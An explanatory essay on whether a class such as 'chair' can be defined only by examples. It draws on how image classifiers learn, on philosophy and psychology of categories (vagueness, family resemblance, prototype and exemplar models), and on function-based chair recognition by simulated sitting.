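# Can a class such as "chair" be defined only by examples? Learned categories, intrinsic concepts and the limits of generalisation

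## What does it mean to say that "chair" can only be defined by examples?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "chair", "table" or "dog". Since the 2010s most image classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by running the program on pictures that people have already labelled. One argument about the limits of these programs starts from the claim that nobody can state what makes something a chair, and people can only point to chairs. According to this argument, a network therefore learns the class as a collection of examples, recognises new chairs by their similarity to those examples, and makes mistakes on anything unlike them.

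In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Intelligence without Representation* that "the concept of what is a chair is hard to characterize simply". No vision program of the time could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. Brooks complained that researchers hid this difficulty from themselves by doing the hard work of abstraction on their own and leaving the program little to do but search. Programs later learned to recognise chairs by training on examples. Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic*, a philosophical study of neural networks, opens with Brooks's remark and adds that "chair" became a routine test category in public competitions for labelling photographs, with neural networks taking the best scores.

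### How a network learns from labelled photographs

A computer stores a colour photograph of a wooden kitchen chair as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel, as Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) explain to Stanford students in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*. A photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high contains 1.44 million numbers, and no single one shows that the picture contains a chair. Moving the camera changes all the pixels, though the chair stays the same. Dimmer light or a coat over the chair's back also changes them. A programmer can write out the steps for sorting a list of numbers, but Li and colleagues see no obvious way to do the same for recognising a cat or any other class of that sort.

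A network turns the numbers into a decision through layers of small calculations called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it. Plus Magazine explains that people choose how the layers are arranged, while training sets the weights. The network also applies a simple operation between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without this operation, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

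By the last layer but one, the photograph of the kitchen chair has become a much shorter list, often of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. This list is the photograph's embedding. It helps to think of it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The final layer turns the embedding into class scores, one for each name on a list that the engineers fixed in advance. If x is the embedding, the scores are

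Wx + b

where W is a table of weights with one row for each class, and b holds one further number for each class. The score for "chair" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, using the weights in the "chair" row, plus the constant for "chair".

Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are meaningless. Training requires labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the class they are said to belong to. Suppose the kitchen chair is labelled "chair", and the network returns 3.2 for "chair", 5.1 for "table" and −1.7 for "dog". (The numbers come from Li and colleagues, who use them for other classes.) A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. This gives 0.13 for "chair", 0.87 for "table" and about 0.001 for "dog", so the network has misclassified the chair as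 a table.

The size of the mistake is called the loss. In this scheme it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label, here about 2.04. It would be zero if the network had given "chair" a probability of 1. For every weight, the training program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this across thousands or millions of labelled examples to reduce the average loss. The engineers then test the network on photographs they kept out of the training.

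In this procedure, the word "chair" only marks a row of W. After training, the network keeps the weights but not the photographs. A much simpler program, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which Li and colleagues teach first, stores every training image with its label and gives a new picture the label of the most similar stored one. It literally recognises chairs by their likeness to examples. It takes some mathematics to find out whether a neural network does something equivalent without stored images.

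The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the kinds of input from which the engineers drew their examples. A furniture catalogue, for instance, contains many upright chairs against white backgrounds, a few chairs seen from behind, and no chairs hanging from a ceiling. An input is out-of-distribution if its kind is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, separates new samples from the same population, such as next year's catalogue, from cases that belong to a new population. Rohlfs gives the example of a picture of a lion on a city block, which people recognise at once but some popular classifiers got wrong. Rohlfs places cartoons a step further away, because a drawing relates to its subject by different rules from a photograph. For a network trained only on photographs, the lion and the cartoon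 are both out-of-distribution.

Whether something is out-of-distribution depends on the training data. A beanbag is out-of-distribution for the catalogue network, but not for a network trained on pictures of student rooms. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the main mathematical theories of learning assume that new data resemble the training data, and offer no guarantees in the general case when they don't. A network may still classify out-of-distribution data correctly without such a guarantee.

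### Definitions by condition, by list and by pointing

*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, an essay on machine learning and AI safety, describes three kinds of definition that matter for learning machines. An intensional definition states the conditions a thing must meet to belong to a class, as in "a bachelor is an unmarried man". An extensional definition lists every member of the class, such as all the countries of the European Union. An ostensive definition points to some members and leaves the learner to generalise, which is how most children learn the word "dog".

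A set of labelled photographs is an ostensive definition of "chair". It is a fairly rich one, because it also includes tables and dogs under their own labels and so shows things that are not chairs. Although the set is a list, it is not an extensional definition, because it lists only some chairs and the classifier is meant to deal with the others.

A triangle is a plane figure with three straight sides. This intensional definition determines whether any possible figure is a triangle, including figures nobody has ever drawn. But the obvious criteria for a similar definition of "chair" (four legs, a seat, a back) would exclude some chairs.

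In 1690 John Locke wondered how a mind that has met only particular triangles forms the general idea of a triangle, which must cover both equilateral and scalene triangles although no single figure can be both. Berkeley and Hume answered that it never does, and that we instead think of particular triangles and let them stand for the rest. Buckner finds two gaps in that answer. It doesn't explain how the thinker knows that only the relevant aspects of the examples, their three sides and not their size, have played a part, or how the thinker knows that the examples were varied enough to stand for the whole class. The definition of a triangle helps somewhat with both problems, but there is no such definition for chairs. Both problems also apply to a set of training photographs.

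Classes that have definitions can also be learned from examples. Buckner notes that even small three-layer networks have learned to sort triangles with high accuracy, though anyone could have stated the rule. To use a definition in a program, someone has to turn its words into operations on pixels. This is manageable for "three straight sides" in clean drawings, where the program can find the edges and then count the corners. To do the same for "has a seat", a programmer would first need a way of recognising seats, and seats are about as hard to characterise as chairs.

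### What "intrinsic" can mean

Examples seem to leave out an intrinsic description of the class, one that specifies what makes something a chair without referring to a set of labelled cases. "Intrinsic description" has at least three meanings, and the argument looks quite different depending on which one a person has in mind.

A definition of "chair" may mean a rule, written by people, that states the conditions for being a chair. It may mean a property that chairs share and other things lack, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Or it may mean a label-free representation, which is a pattern in a network's embeddings that picks out chairs without relying on labels supplied by people.

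A property shared by the objects, a written rule and a label-free representation can each exist without the others. Gold had its atomic number long before anyone could have written it down. A customs office could write a rule for which imports are subject to the duty on chairs, and the rule might settle every case without tracking any property the objects share apart from meeting it. A network trained without labels might put photographs of chairs close together because so many of them show dining rooms. This would be a label-free representation of a sort, but it would be based on a fact about the rooms.

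Writers on machine learning sometimes conflate these meanings. In *Machine learning and essentialism*, Šekrst and Skansi discuss earlier researchers' idea that machine learning amounts to choosing the "essential" attributes for a machine to search for. Such an attribute would be both a property of the objects and part of a rule that someone had given the machine. Šekrst and Skansi think this idea fits only some kinds of machine learning, and often not deep networks, for which they prefer accounts based on similarity.

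### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place the argument can be set out as follows.

1. Nobody knows an adequate rule for "chair".
2. So the class reaches a network only through labelled examples.
3. So the network's criterion for "chair" is similarity to those examples.
4. So its verdicts are reliable only near those examples.

Each "so" depends on a premise that the argument leaves unstated. A critic can reject that premise and keep everything above it.

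Anyone who denies step 1 has to produce the rule. The evidence is past attempts at a definition, and how well each one handles awkward furniture and matches people's judgements of borderline cases. Whether a definition is adequate depends on who or what will use it. A dictionary entry that mentions a seat and a back may be good enough for a reader who can already pick out seats and backs, yet be useless to a program that starts from 1.44 million pixel values. Step 1 also concerns only written rules, so it would still be true if all chairs shared some property that nobody had managed to put into words.

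If step 1 is right, engineers cannot program the class in directly, and examples are the natural substitute. Seoul National University teaches its students this method by comparing it to teaching a child: instead of describing in code what each category looks like, one provides many examples of it. But there may be other ways. An engineer might describe chairs loosely in words to a network that already connects words with pictures. The network could then sort pictures without any labelled examples for the task, which is called zero-shot classification. A program might look for an affordance, an action that an object makes possible for a given body, in this case sitting. Or a network might group unlabelled photographs in a way that puts the chairs together.

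Labelled examples can also be supplemented with other knowledge. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* points out that a person who meets a dog for the first time already has the idea of a living animate being, and applies to the dog what holds of such beings in general. The same essay proposes giving an algorithm this kind of knowledge directly, by supplying videos of animated things in motion and the information that dogs are among them. Testing step 2 therefore requires an experiment that withholds the labelled chairs, supplies the network with something else, and checks whether it still recognises chairs.

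Even if step 2 is also granted, what is learned from examples need not be stored as examples. Ilievski and colleagues separate the process of generalising from its product, which can be a symbolic definition, a list of attributes with their bounds, a prototype (a summary such as the average member) or a set of exemplars (remembered individual members). For instance, a decision tree, which is a program that sorts cases by a series of questions, can learn explicit conditions on seat height and the presence of a back from labelled furniture. It then applies those conditions without using the original examples. Whether a neural network also learns such conditions, or in effect compares new cases with its examples, has to be determined through the mathematics of training and close inspection of trained networks.

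Similarity also depends on how it is measured. Li and colleagues show a photograph of a woman beside three altered copies, one partly blocked out, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. Measured pixel by pixel, all three are equally far from the original, though most people would not notice the shift. If networks do rely on similarity, it is presumably similarity between embeddings, and training shapes those embeddings.

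That makes it possible to accept step 3 and still deny step 4. How far similarity supports generalisation depends on which differences it counts. If the embedding of the kitchen chair hardly changes when someone turns the chair upside down, then the upside-down chair lies near the training examples, however rare such pictures were among them. Ilievski and colleagues accept this for programs that work from stored instances, which they describe as robust to shifts in the data if an adequate representation is available. The relevant evidence is how often networks err on out-of-distribution inputs, but researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as far from the training examples. If "near" just means "close enough for the network to get it right", step 4 is true by definition and no experiment could refute it.

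Step 4 could also be true while step 3 is false. In an example from the essay on definitions, someone has only ever seen small black dogs, and has never seen anything else that is small and black. That person can use the rule "small and black" to separate dogs from everything else around them, without comparing anything to remembered dogs. Elsewhere, the rule would include small black rocks and exclude white poodles. So a network's failures far from its training data do not show that it was working by similarity.

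People also learn many of their categories from examples. Ilievski and colleagues nonetheless say that people recognise out-of-distribution cases robustly, largely because they have prior knowledge of how physical things and other people behave. Anyone who attributes the limits of networks to the use of examples alone has to explain why children, who also learn from examples, do not end up with the same limits.

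## Can anyone write down a definition of a chair?

On 8 November 1903 the novelist H. G. Wells told the Oxford Philosophical Society that, with the help of an intelligent joiner, he could defeat any definition of a chair. In the printed version of the talk, *Scepticism of the Instrument* (1905), he listed armchairs, kitchen chairs, dentists' chairs, thrones, opera stalls, and chairs that gradually become benches or settees. Wells thought that people group all these under one word because the brain has a limited number of pigeon-holes, and that they then wrongly suppose all chairs share a "chairishness". He added that this hardly matters in practical life, since someone who orders two eggs for breakfast gets two eggs that will do.

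Suppose the definition is "a raised seat for one person, with a back and four legs". The joiner could answer with a chair on a single central column, which the definition excludes, or a wooden horse on four legs whose saddle has a backrest, which it includes. These are counterexamples only because the audience agrees that the first is a chair and the second isn't. Wells's challenge therefore depends on people recognising chairs better than they can define them.

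The joiner could also make something that nobody could confidently classify as a chair or as something else. In *Vagueness* (1937), the philosopher Max Black imagined a museum that displays thousands of objects in a line, from a Chippendale chair at one end to a small, nondescript lump of wood at the other. Each exhibit differs from its neighbour by the least amount anyone could notice. A visitor who starts at the Chippendale and calls each exhibit a chair will find no obvious place to stop. A definition that settled every case would have to put the boundary between two neighbours that look almost the same, and nobody would have much reason to prefer that spot to the next one along.

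This is a problem for sharp definitions, but a definition can be as vague as the word it defines. "A seat for one person with a back" leaves open how high the back must be. Somewhere along Black's line of chairs, it becomes doubtful whether the definition applies, perhaps in much the same stretch where people begin to doubt that they are looking at chairs. Vagueness also affects classes that have accepted definitions. Black begins his paper with a draughtsman's line, which looks like a corrugated trench under a microscope. The definition of a triangle is exact for ideal figures, but drawn triangles only come close to meeting it.

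Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a different difficulty in 1953 when he argued that the things a word refers to need not have any feature in common. Tennis, chess and patience are all games, yet it is hard to name anything that all games share. He suggested that they resemble one another as members of a family do. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, illustrated the idea with letters that stand for features. The members of a class might be AB, BC, CD and DE, so that each shares a feature with at least one other but no feature is common to all four. A class like this can still have a sharp boundary, whereas the class of tall people has none, even though its members all belong to it because of a single feature, their height.

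Wittgenstein was arguing against the old expectation that all the things a word covers share something that makes them what they are. *Vagueness and Family Resemblance* (Ben-Yami, 2015) opens with Plato's Meno, who is asked what virtue is and says that men, women, the young and the old each have a different virtue. Socrates wanted the one thing that made them all virtues. Later thinkers turned this expectation into what *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) calls the Classical Theory, which holds that most concepts are built like intensional definitions, from conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Margolis and Laurence write elsewhere that the theory has few adherents today.

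### Structure and purpose

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tried to define "chair" in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In *The Function of Structures*, he starts with "a thing with legs and a back and seat", but finds that many chairs don't divide into those parts. He decides that chairs have little in common except their intended use, a claim that experiments on function and makers' intentions can test. But "something you can sit upon" is too broad a definition, because people can sit on almost anything. In *Bridge-Definitions*, Minsky generalises that definitions based on structure are usually too tight and those based on purpose are usually too loose.

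Minsky's remedy is to use both kinds of description at once, joined by a network of links between the parts of a chair and the needs of a sitting body. Someone who knows how the height of a seat, the backrest and the room for the knees each help a sitter can work out that a box with no legs or back will serve as a chair if it is the right height and the sitter can manage without a backrest or room to bend the knees. Simply requiring an object to have legs, a back and a seat as well as being something to sit on wouldn't help, because every chair that the structural definition wrongly excluded would still be excluded.

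This explains how people can use a box as a seat, but most of them wouldn't call the box a chair. Sofas and car seats also have parts that suit a sitting body, so the network would need further conditions to exclude them. Minsky doesn't claim to have a finished definition. He expects that people often can't define meanings in "compact sequences of words", and he regards verbal explanations as partial hints that a learner has to fill in by watching and working. His proposal improves on both simple definitions, but it doesn't supply the rule described as missing in step 1.

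### Typical and borderline members

In the 1970s psychologists began to collect evidence on how people use such words. Rosch and Mervis gave 400 students the names of everyday things and 90 seconds per name to list the thing's attributes. The names came from six broad categories, with 20 members from each. Furniture, for example, ranged from chair and sofa to vase and telephone. In four of the categories the researchers found just one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and in the other two they found none. Some of these shared attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were also true of many things outside the category.

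Rosch and Mervis then gave each item a family-resemblance score. For each of the item's attributes, they counted how many of the 20 members of the category had it, and they added up the counts. They compared these scores with other people's ratings of how well each item fitted their idea of the category, which psychologists call typicality. The two rankings were very close, with a correlation of 0.88 for furniture and between 0.84 and 0.94 across the six categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The five most typical pieces of furniture had 13 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure all furniture must share something because the word makes them think of the best examples, which do share a lot.

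Furniture is a much broader class than chairs, however. Rosch and Mervis ran another experiment with 15 pictures each of chairs, cars, trucks, aeroplanes, tables and lamps. This time they found many more attributes that belonged to every member of a class. Typicality still followed family resemblance, with a correlation of 0.81 for chairs. So "chair" fits Wittgenstein's pattern less well than "furniture" does, and a definition could draw on more shared attributes. But two judges had chosen the pictures so that even the worst example was clearly a chair. The pictures didn't include Wells's settees and benches, and a list of attributes common to 15 clear chairs may also fit some stools.

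In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then asked them all again in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends, and many gave a different answer the second time. According to *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, an essay on the psychology of concepts, they changed their minds on 22% of the intermediate items and on fewer than 3% of the clear ones, so carelessness can't explain the difference. *Categories and Concepts*, a Noba textbook chapter, describes similar results from Hampton (1979), whose subjects only just accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just rejected sponges, with no obvious break between members and non-members.

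When people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, no rule that gives one fixed answer for each object can match all their judgements. It can at most match the clear cases and stipulate an answer for the rest. But the experiment tested the boundary of "furniture", and chairs are among the clearest examples of furniture. Measuring how much people disagree about "chair" would require a similar study of stools, benches and beanbags.

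### Prototypes and exemplars

Psychologists have proposed two main models of how people could sort things without a definition. In a prototype model, a person compares a new thing with a summary of each class, such as its average. In an exemplar model, which Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978, the person compares it with every remembered member of each class.

Prototype and exemplar models differ most when few members of a class are close to its average. In a group of ten-year-olds and their fathers, for example, almost nobody is of average height. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) describes experiments by Rips and Collins in which people rated a person of average height as more typical of such a group, but thought someone of a common height for a child or a father was more likely to belong to it. A prototype model explains the typicality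 ratings, and an exemplar model explains the membership judgements.

Robert Nosofsky gave the exemplar model its best-known mathematical form. Each remembered thing is a point in a space whose dimensions might be height, width and so on. The similarity between a new object and a remembered one falls off with the distance between them:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

Here exp means e raised to the power in brackets, and c sets how quickly similarity fades. To find the probability that a person will say "chair", the model adds up the similarities to all remembered chairs and divides by the total for all the classes on offer:

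P(chair) = summed similarity to chairs ÷ summed similarity to all exemplars

Suppose someone remembers two chairs and two stools, and c is 1. A new object lies at distances 1 and 2 from the chairs and 3 and 1.5 from the stools. Its similarities to the chairs are 0.368 and 0.135, for a total of 0.503. Its similarities to the stools are 0.050 and 0.223, for a total of 0.273. The probability of "chair" is 0.503 divided by 0.776, or about 0.65. The nearer chair contributes most of the chair total. If c rises to 3, distant exemplars count for much less and the probability rises to about 0.82. With a very large c, only the nearest exemplar matters, and the model becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier.

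The formula also gives odd results for objects far from the examples. Adding 9 to each of the four distances makes the object nothing like any remembered chair or stool. Every similarity shrinks by the same factor, about 8,100, so the probability of "chair" is still 0.65. A person would probably say that the object was neither. The formula cannot give that answer because it only divides the probability among the available classes, as the softmax does in a neural network. A model that also requires a minimum similarity can reject the object. In Hampton's version of the prototype model, for example, people accept something as a member once its similarity to the prototype passes a threshold.

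Hampton tested the threshold idea on 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items in 17 categories. If people judge membership by similarity to a prototype, they should accept more typical items more often. Typicality alone predicted about 86% of the variation in how often people accepted an item. Some of this variation was easy to predict because the list included obvious non-members, such as "car" under animals. For the 324 items that divided opinion, the correlation between predicted and actual acceptance was still 0.85.

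These studies used words and attributes that people could list. Photographs are harder, because nobody knows the dimensions along which people compare them. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, took the dimensions from computer vision. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten classes, which included cat, truck and ship but not chair. They represented each photograph in several ways, including as raw pixels and as embeddings from different neural networks, and used prototype and exemplar models to predict how often people would choose each class.

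The choice of representation mattered far more than the choice of model. Embeddings from two networks trained on labelled images predicted people's choices well, while raw pixels and embeddings from a network trained without labels did poorly. The better prototype models, which could adjust the weight of each dimension, did about as well as the exemplar models, even though they made one comparison per class instead of a thousand. This was surprising because laboratory studies with simple artificial shapes had mostly favoured exemplar models. Battleday and colleagues ran simulations that suggest why. In a space with few dimensions, a complicated class needs a complicated boundary, which exemplar models can provide, but a simple boundary is often enough when there are many dimensions.

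They also caution that both of the successful networks had learned embeddings in which simple boundaries separate the classes, which could favour prototypes. But prototypes also did about as well as exemplars on raw pixels. The study is also limited as evidence about definitions, because the photographs were only 32 pixels wide before enlargement and people often disagreed because they couldn't make out the animal. Doubt about bookends is different, since everyone knows exactly what the object is.

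### Does graded judgement rule out a definition?

Some chairs are better examples than others, but this doesn't show that "chair" has no definition, because people also grade the members of classes that do have one. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) compared fruit, vegetables, sports and vehicles with four well-defined classes: odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. Their subjects rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, just as they did with fruit. In a second experiment, subjects were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to the class. Armstrong and colleagues then asked new subjects whether membership in each class was a matter of degree. These subjects said that "odd number" was well defined, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

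People will call 400 a better even number than 798, even though divisibility by two doesn't come in degrees. Armstrong and colleagues outline a theory that would explain this, in which a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for identifying members quickly. In Hampton's example, a woman is a grandmother if she is the mother of a parent, while white hair and home baking only help people guess that she is one. "Chair" might work in the same way, with legs and a back helping people identify chairs quickly and something else determining membership.

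So typicality ratings, including the 0.81 for chairs, don't show that a definition is missing. The disagreements over borderline cases are stronger evidence, because people who know the rule for even numbers don't change their minds about whether 798 is even. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because two people who share a rule may still disagree about bookends if the rule contains a vague word or one of them interprets the question more loosely.

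People's failure to state a rule is also weak evidence that none exists. Most English speakers follow rules for ordering adjectives that they can't state. Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent attributes that define a category. But finding a rule wouldn't show that people use it. Hampton notes that "feathered biped" picks out the birds simply because feathers and two legs happen to go together in the world. Someone could recognise birds by their likeness to a prototype, without ever using the definition, and get the same answers.

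People may also reject a definition if it seems to exclude an example they are sure of. Noba recounts that an astronomical organisation tried to define "planet", and some astronomers refused to use the definition because they thought it might exclude Neptune. They were more certain that Neptune was a planet than of any rule. Wells's audience would likewise have trusted their own judgement of his joiner's chairs over a definition. If a definition has to agree with such judgements, it depends on people already recognising examples.

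Step 1 therefore holds in a limited form. None of the proposals here gives a short rule that matches how people use "chair", and because the word is vague, a perfect match is probably impossible. A longer or less obvious rule might still fit the clear cases.

### How far people rely on examples

Hampton's 86% suggests that people mostly sort everyday things by likeness, but 36 of his 482 items fell well away from the prediction. Fewer people accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish than the animals' typicality predicted, and more people accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit. Hampton's explanation is that people give more weight to appearance when they rate typicality, and more to an item's underlying nature when they decide what it is.

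In a 1989 experiment that Hampton discusses, Rips tried to separate similarity from class membership. In one case, he asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. Across such cases, 63% assigned the object to the class whose members vary in size, here pizza, but 69% of those who judged similarity found it more like the class with a fixed size, here the coin. People seem to have categorised the object using their knowledge that coins come in fixed sizes rather than its resemblance to a coin. Hampton replies that people may require a closer likeness before they call something a coin, in which case a similarity model can still explain the judgement. He also cites a later study in which the difference between the two judgements appeared only when people thought aloud.

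Knowing where something came from doesn't always outweigh how it looks and behaves. In another of Hampton's studies, people read about a fruit that had grown on an orange tree but, because of special growing conditions, looked and tasted like a lemon. Only a third said it was really an orange. When a special diet had made the offspring of two zebras look and behave like a horse, again only a third said it was really a zebra.

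So people depend heavily on likeness to what they already know, as networks do according to the argument. Researchers haven't settled whether people compare new things with individual examples or with a summary, and for photographs the two models predict people's choices about equally well. But people compare much more than looks. Rosch and Mervis's students listed what people do with a thing as well as its visible parts, and Hampton includes function and origin among the attributes of a prototype. People also learn some of these attributes by being told about them, without meeting an example. A labelled photograph of a chair records its appearance and name, so a network trained only on such photographs has to infer what chairs are for from how they look, if it learns this at all.

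## Can a chair be recognised by what it is for?

A kitchen chair, a throne and an office chair on a single column look different, but people sit on all of them. An engineer might therefore give a program a definition of sitting instead of labelled photographs, and let the program work out which objects qualify. This proposal relies on purpose alone, whereas Minsky wanted to combine purpose with structure. If the proposal worked, it would describe the class intrinsically, because the definition would refer to bodies and surfaces rather than to labelled chairs.

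The psychologist James J. Gibson argued in 1979 that people see directly what they can do with the things around them, without first working out what those things are called. He called these possible actions affordances. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a ledge, which people can or can't sit on depending on the length of their legs, and a pushchair, which seats a baby but not an adult. So to tell whether someone can sit on an object, a program needs some description of the sitter as well as measurements of the object.

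### Reasoning from shape to use

In *Learning Physical Descriptions from Functional Definitions, Examples, and Precedents*, Winston, Binford and colleagues (1984) thought it was too hard to tell a vision program what things look like, and easier to tell it what they are for. Cups come in many shapes, but one description of what a cup does might cover them all.

Seng-Beng Ho applied this idea to chairs in a 1987 doctoral thesis. Ho wanted a single functional definition for both the ordinary chair and the Balans chair, which has a forward-sloping seat, a knee rest and no back. *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance* (Ho, 2022) explains the approach using a simplified human body, seen from the side, with four joints. When the body stands, all four joints are tense. When it sits on the floor or on a box, two are tense. When it leans back in a chair, all four can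 relax. A chair is then roughly a stable, raised support that lets the whole body relax.

This simplified body has no muscles, so it can't be used to explain why a Balans chair is comfortable. When a real person sits on one, their sloping thighs let the back muscles relax without the torso falling backwards. In the thesis, Ho avoided the problem by adding a back to the Balans chair. The altered chair still looked very unlike an ordinary one, so Ho had shown that one definition can cover very different shapes, although Ho had to change this chair to suit the definition.

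Ho's analysis used flat cross-sections of objects that were already upright. Stark and Bowyer (1991) built a program that took a complete three-dimensional description of an object, in any orientation, and decided whether it was a chair. The program used five geometric tests instead of stored models of particular chairs. The tests covered the angle between surfaces, their dimensions, their closeness to one another, the free space around them and the stability of the whole object.

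Given an armchair lying on its side, for example, the program first lists every surface of a suitable size for a seat, including the seat itself, its underside and the back. It works out how to turn the object to make each surface horizontal, then checks whether the surface would be at a suitable height. The back fails this test because nothing would hold it up at the right height. The program next checks that there is room above the surface for a torso and in front of it for legs. It also puts weight on various points of the surface to see whether the object would tip over, which rules out the underside. Only the seat remains, which is enough for the program to call the object a "conventional chair". If the program also finds an upright surface behind the seat, it reports a straight-back chair, or an armchair if there are also two suitable surfaces at the sides.

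Stark and Bowyer tried the program on 101 objects, which the designers had sorted into chairs and non-chairs by intuition. It accepted 37 of the 38 chairs, but also 17 of the 63 non-chairs, including a trash can that would make a seat if turned upside down. *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition* later extended the work to other categories and more than 250 objects. Most of the disagreement with human judgement again came from objects that could serve a function in some novel orientation.

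Ho complains that Stark and Bowyer gave the ordinary chair and the Balans chair separate definitions, and so missed what the two have in common. This is a weakness, since someone would have to write another definition whenever a designer invented a new way of sitting. Even so, their program shows that a machine can recognise a class without labelled examples, since its limits on size and height came from ergonomics research. But it started from exact descriptions of surfaces and corners, so it never had to find a seat in a photograph.

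### Simulated sitters

*What Makes a Chair a Chair?* (Grabner, Gall and Van Gool, 2011) describes a program that looks for chairs by testing where a person could sit. The program puts a seated human figure at different points in a three-dimensional scan of a scene and checks where it fits. It learned from only a few chairs, and Grabner and colleagues report that it generalised very well to benches and sofas.

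The program still learned from examples, though. In *Detecting Fine-grained Sitting Affordances with Fuzzy Sets*, Seib, Knauf and Paulus (2016) point out that someone had to place the sitting figure by hand on every training chair, and that the program had difficulty with stools, which were not in its training data. They conclude that it had learned how people sit on the kinds of object in its training set, not sitting in general. Their own program uses a model of the body and hand-written rules instead of example furniture. For instance, a seat should be fairly smooth and at a height that lets the knees bend while the feet touch the floor.

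Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2019), in *Is That a Chair?*, replaced this geometric fitting with a physics simulation. They began with a written definition of a chair as an object that can stand stably on a flat, horizontal surface in a way that lets a typical human sit on it stably above the ground. They defined sitting as resting with the weight on the buttocks and thighs and the torso more or less upright.

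Their program first finds out how the object can come to rest. It encloses the object in the smallest box that holds it and lines the box up with the floor. It then simulates dropping the object from many starting angles, 18 degrees apart, running each simulation for about four seconds. If the object has almost stopped moving by the end, the program records its pose. Two poses count as the same if they differ only in where the object is on the floor or which way it faces. An ordinary chair might come to rest on its legs, its back or one side.

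The program then tries to seat a simulated person on the object in each of these stable poses. The person is a jointed figure with nine rigid parts and no arms or feet. For each pose, the program turns the object to 18 different directions and, in each direction, drops the figure from three positions just above the object, which makes 54 attempts per pose. The figure falls passively and may land on the seat, slide off or end up draped over the back.

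After each drop, the program compares the figure's posture with a reference sitting posture. The joint score, J, adds up the differences in the angles at the waist, hips and knees. The rotation score, L, measures how far the torso and thighs have turned from their directions in the reference posture. An attempt counts as a correct sitting if both scores are low enough, the figure is at a suitable height, both thighs and either the head or chest touch the object, and there are enough points of contact overall.

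The program picks the most promising pose, based on the number of correct sittings and the height at which the figure sits. It then calculates a sitting quality, S, for that pose:

S = N × H² ÷ (J × L)

N is the number of correct sittings out of 54. For those sittings, H is the average height in metres, J is the average joint score and L is the average rotation score. Suppose the figure sits correctly 10 times at an average height of 0.5 metres, with an average joint score of 0.5 and an average rotation score of 0.2. Then S is 10 × 0.25 ÷ 0.1, or 25. The program classifies the object as a chair if S is above 5 or N is above 4, provided S is also above a tenth of N. The last condition excludes objects on which the figure sits often but badly.

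Wu and colleagues set the program's thresholds using 20 chairs. They tested it on 300 computer models of objects, 100 from the "chair" class of a public database and 200 from 20 other classes, such as beds, bathtubs and cups. They compared it with two neural networks that classify an object from pictures taken from several sides. These networks had trained on most of a set of 9,843 models, 889 of them chairs.

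| Method | Objects upright | Objects at random angles |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sitting | not reported | 97.7% |
| Network using 20 views | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Network using 12 views | 98.7% | 86.3% |

About two thirds of the objects were not chairs, so always answering "not a chair" would have scored 67%, and 83% is not very impressive by comparison. The networks did slightly better than simulated sitting when the objects were upright, but they depended heavily on that orientation. Networks show the same weakness with photographs of rotated objects. Simulated sitting works at any angle because the program determines which way up the object can stand.

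The program also recognised all 50 real chairs that Wu and colleagues had scanned with a depth camera, and worked out how each should stand. The test included only chairs, so it doesn't show how often the program would mistake other real objects for chairs.

### What the program still took from chairs

Wu and colleagues used a small training set of twenty chairs. They dropped the figure onto these chairs by hand to obtain the reference posture and most of the thresholds, and they squared the height in the formula because this worked better on the same chairs. The written definition doesn't specify how far a torso may lean or how high a seat should be, so they had to get those details from examples.

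The test also relied on knowledge of what each object was. The database models had no reliable scale, so Wu and colleagues first resized each one to suit its class, making a model labelled as a cup the size of a cup. The program did not receive the label, but it received a size based on it. The simulated person had no fixed size either. Although the definition refers to a typical human, the program scaled the figure to the box around each object.

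The scoring is also stricter than the definition. A correct sitting requires the head or chest to touch the object, so a stool without a back would fail, although a typical human can sit on one stably above the ground. Wu and colleagues in effect added a backrest to a definition that was meant to avoid listing parts. With this rule, the program wrongly accepted a TV stand because the figure could lean on an open cabinet door, and a radio because the figure could lean on the antenna. The simulation treated each object as one rigid piece, so neither the door nor the antenna gave way.

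Of two models in the database's "chair" class, one has no seat and the other has only two legs. Human volunteers judged that nobody could sit on them, so Wu and colleagues relabelled both as non-chairs before scoring. Simulated sitting rejected both, but the two networks classified them as chairs when they were upright, which counted as mistakes. The better network scored 99.3% on 300 objects, which means it made two mistakes, presumably on these two models. Under the database's original labels, it would have scored 100%, and simulated sitting would have dropped from 97.7% to 97.0%.

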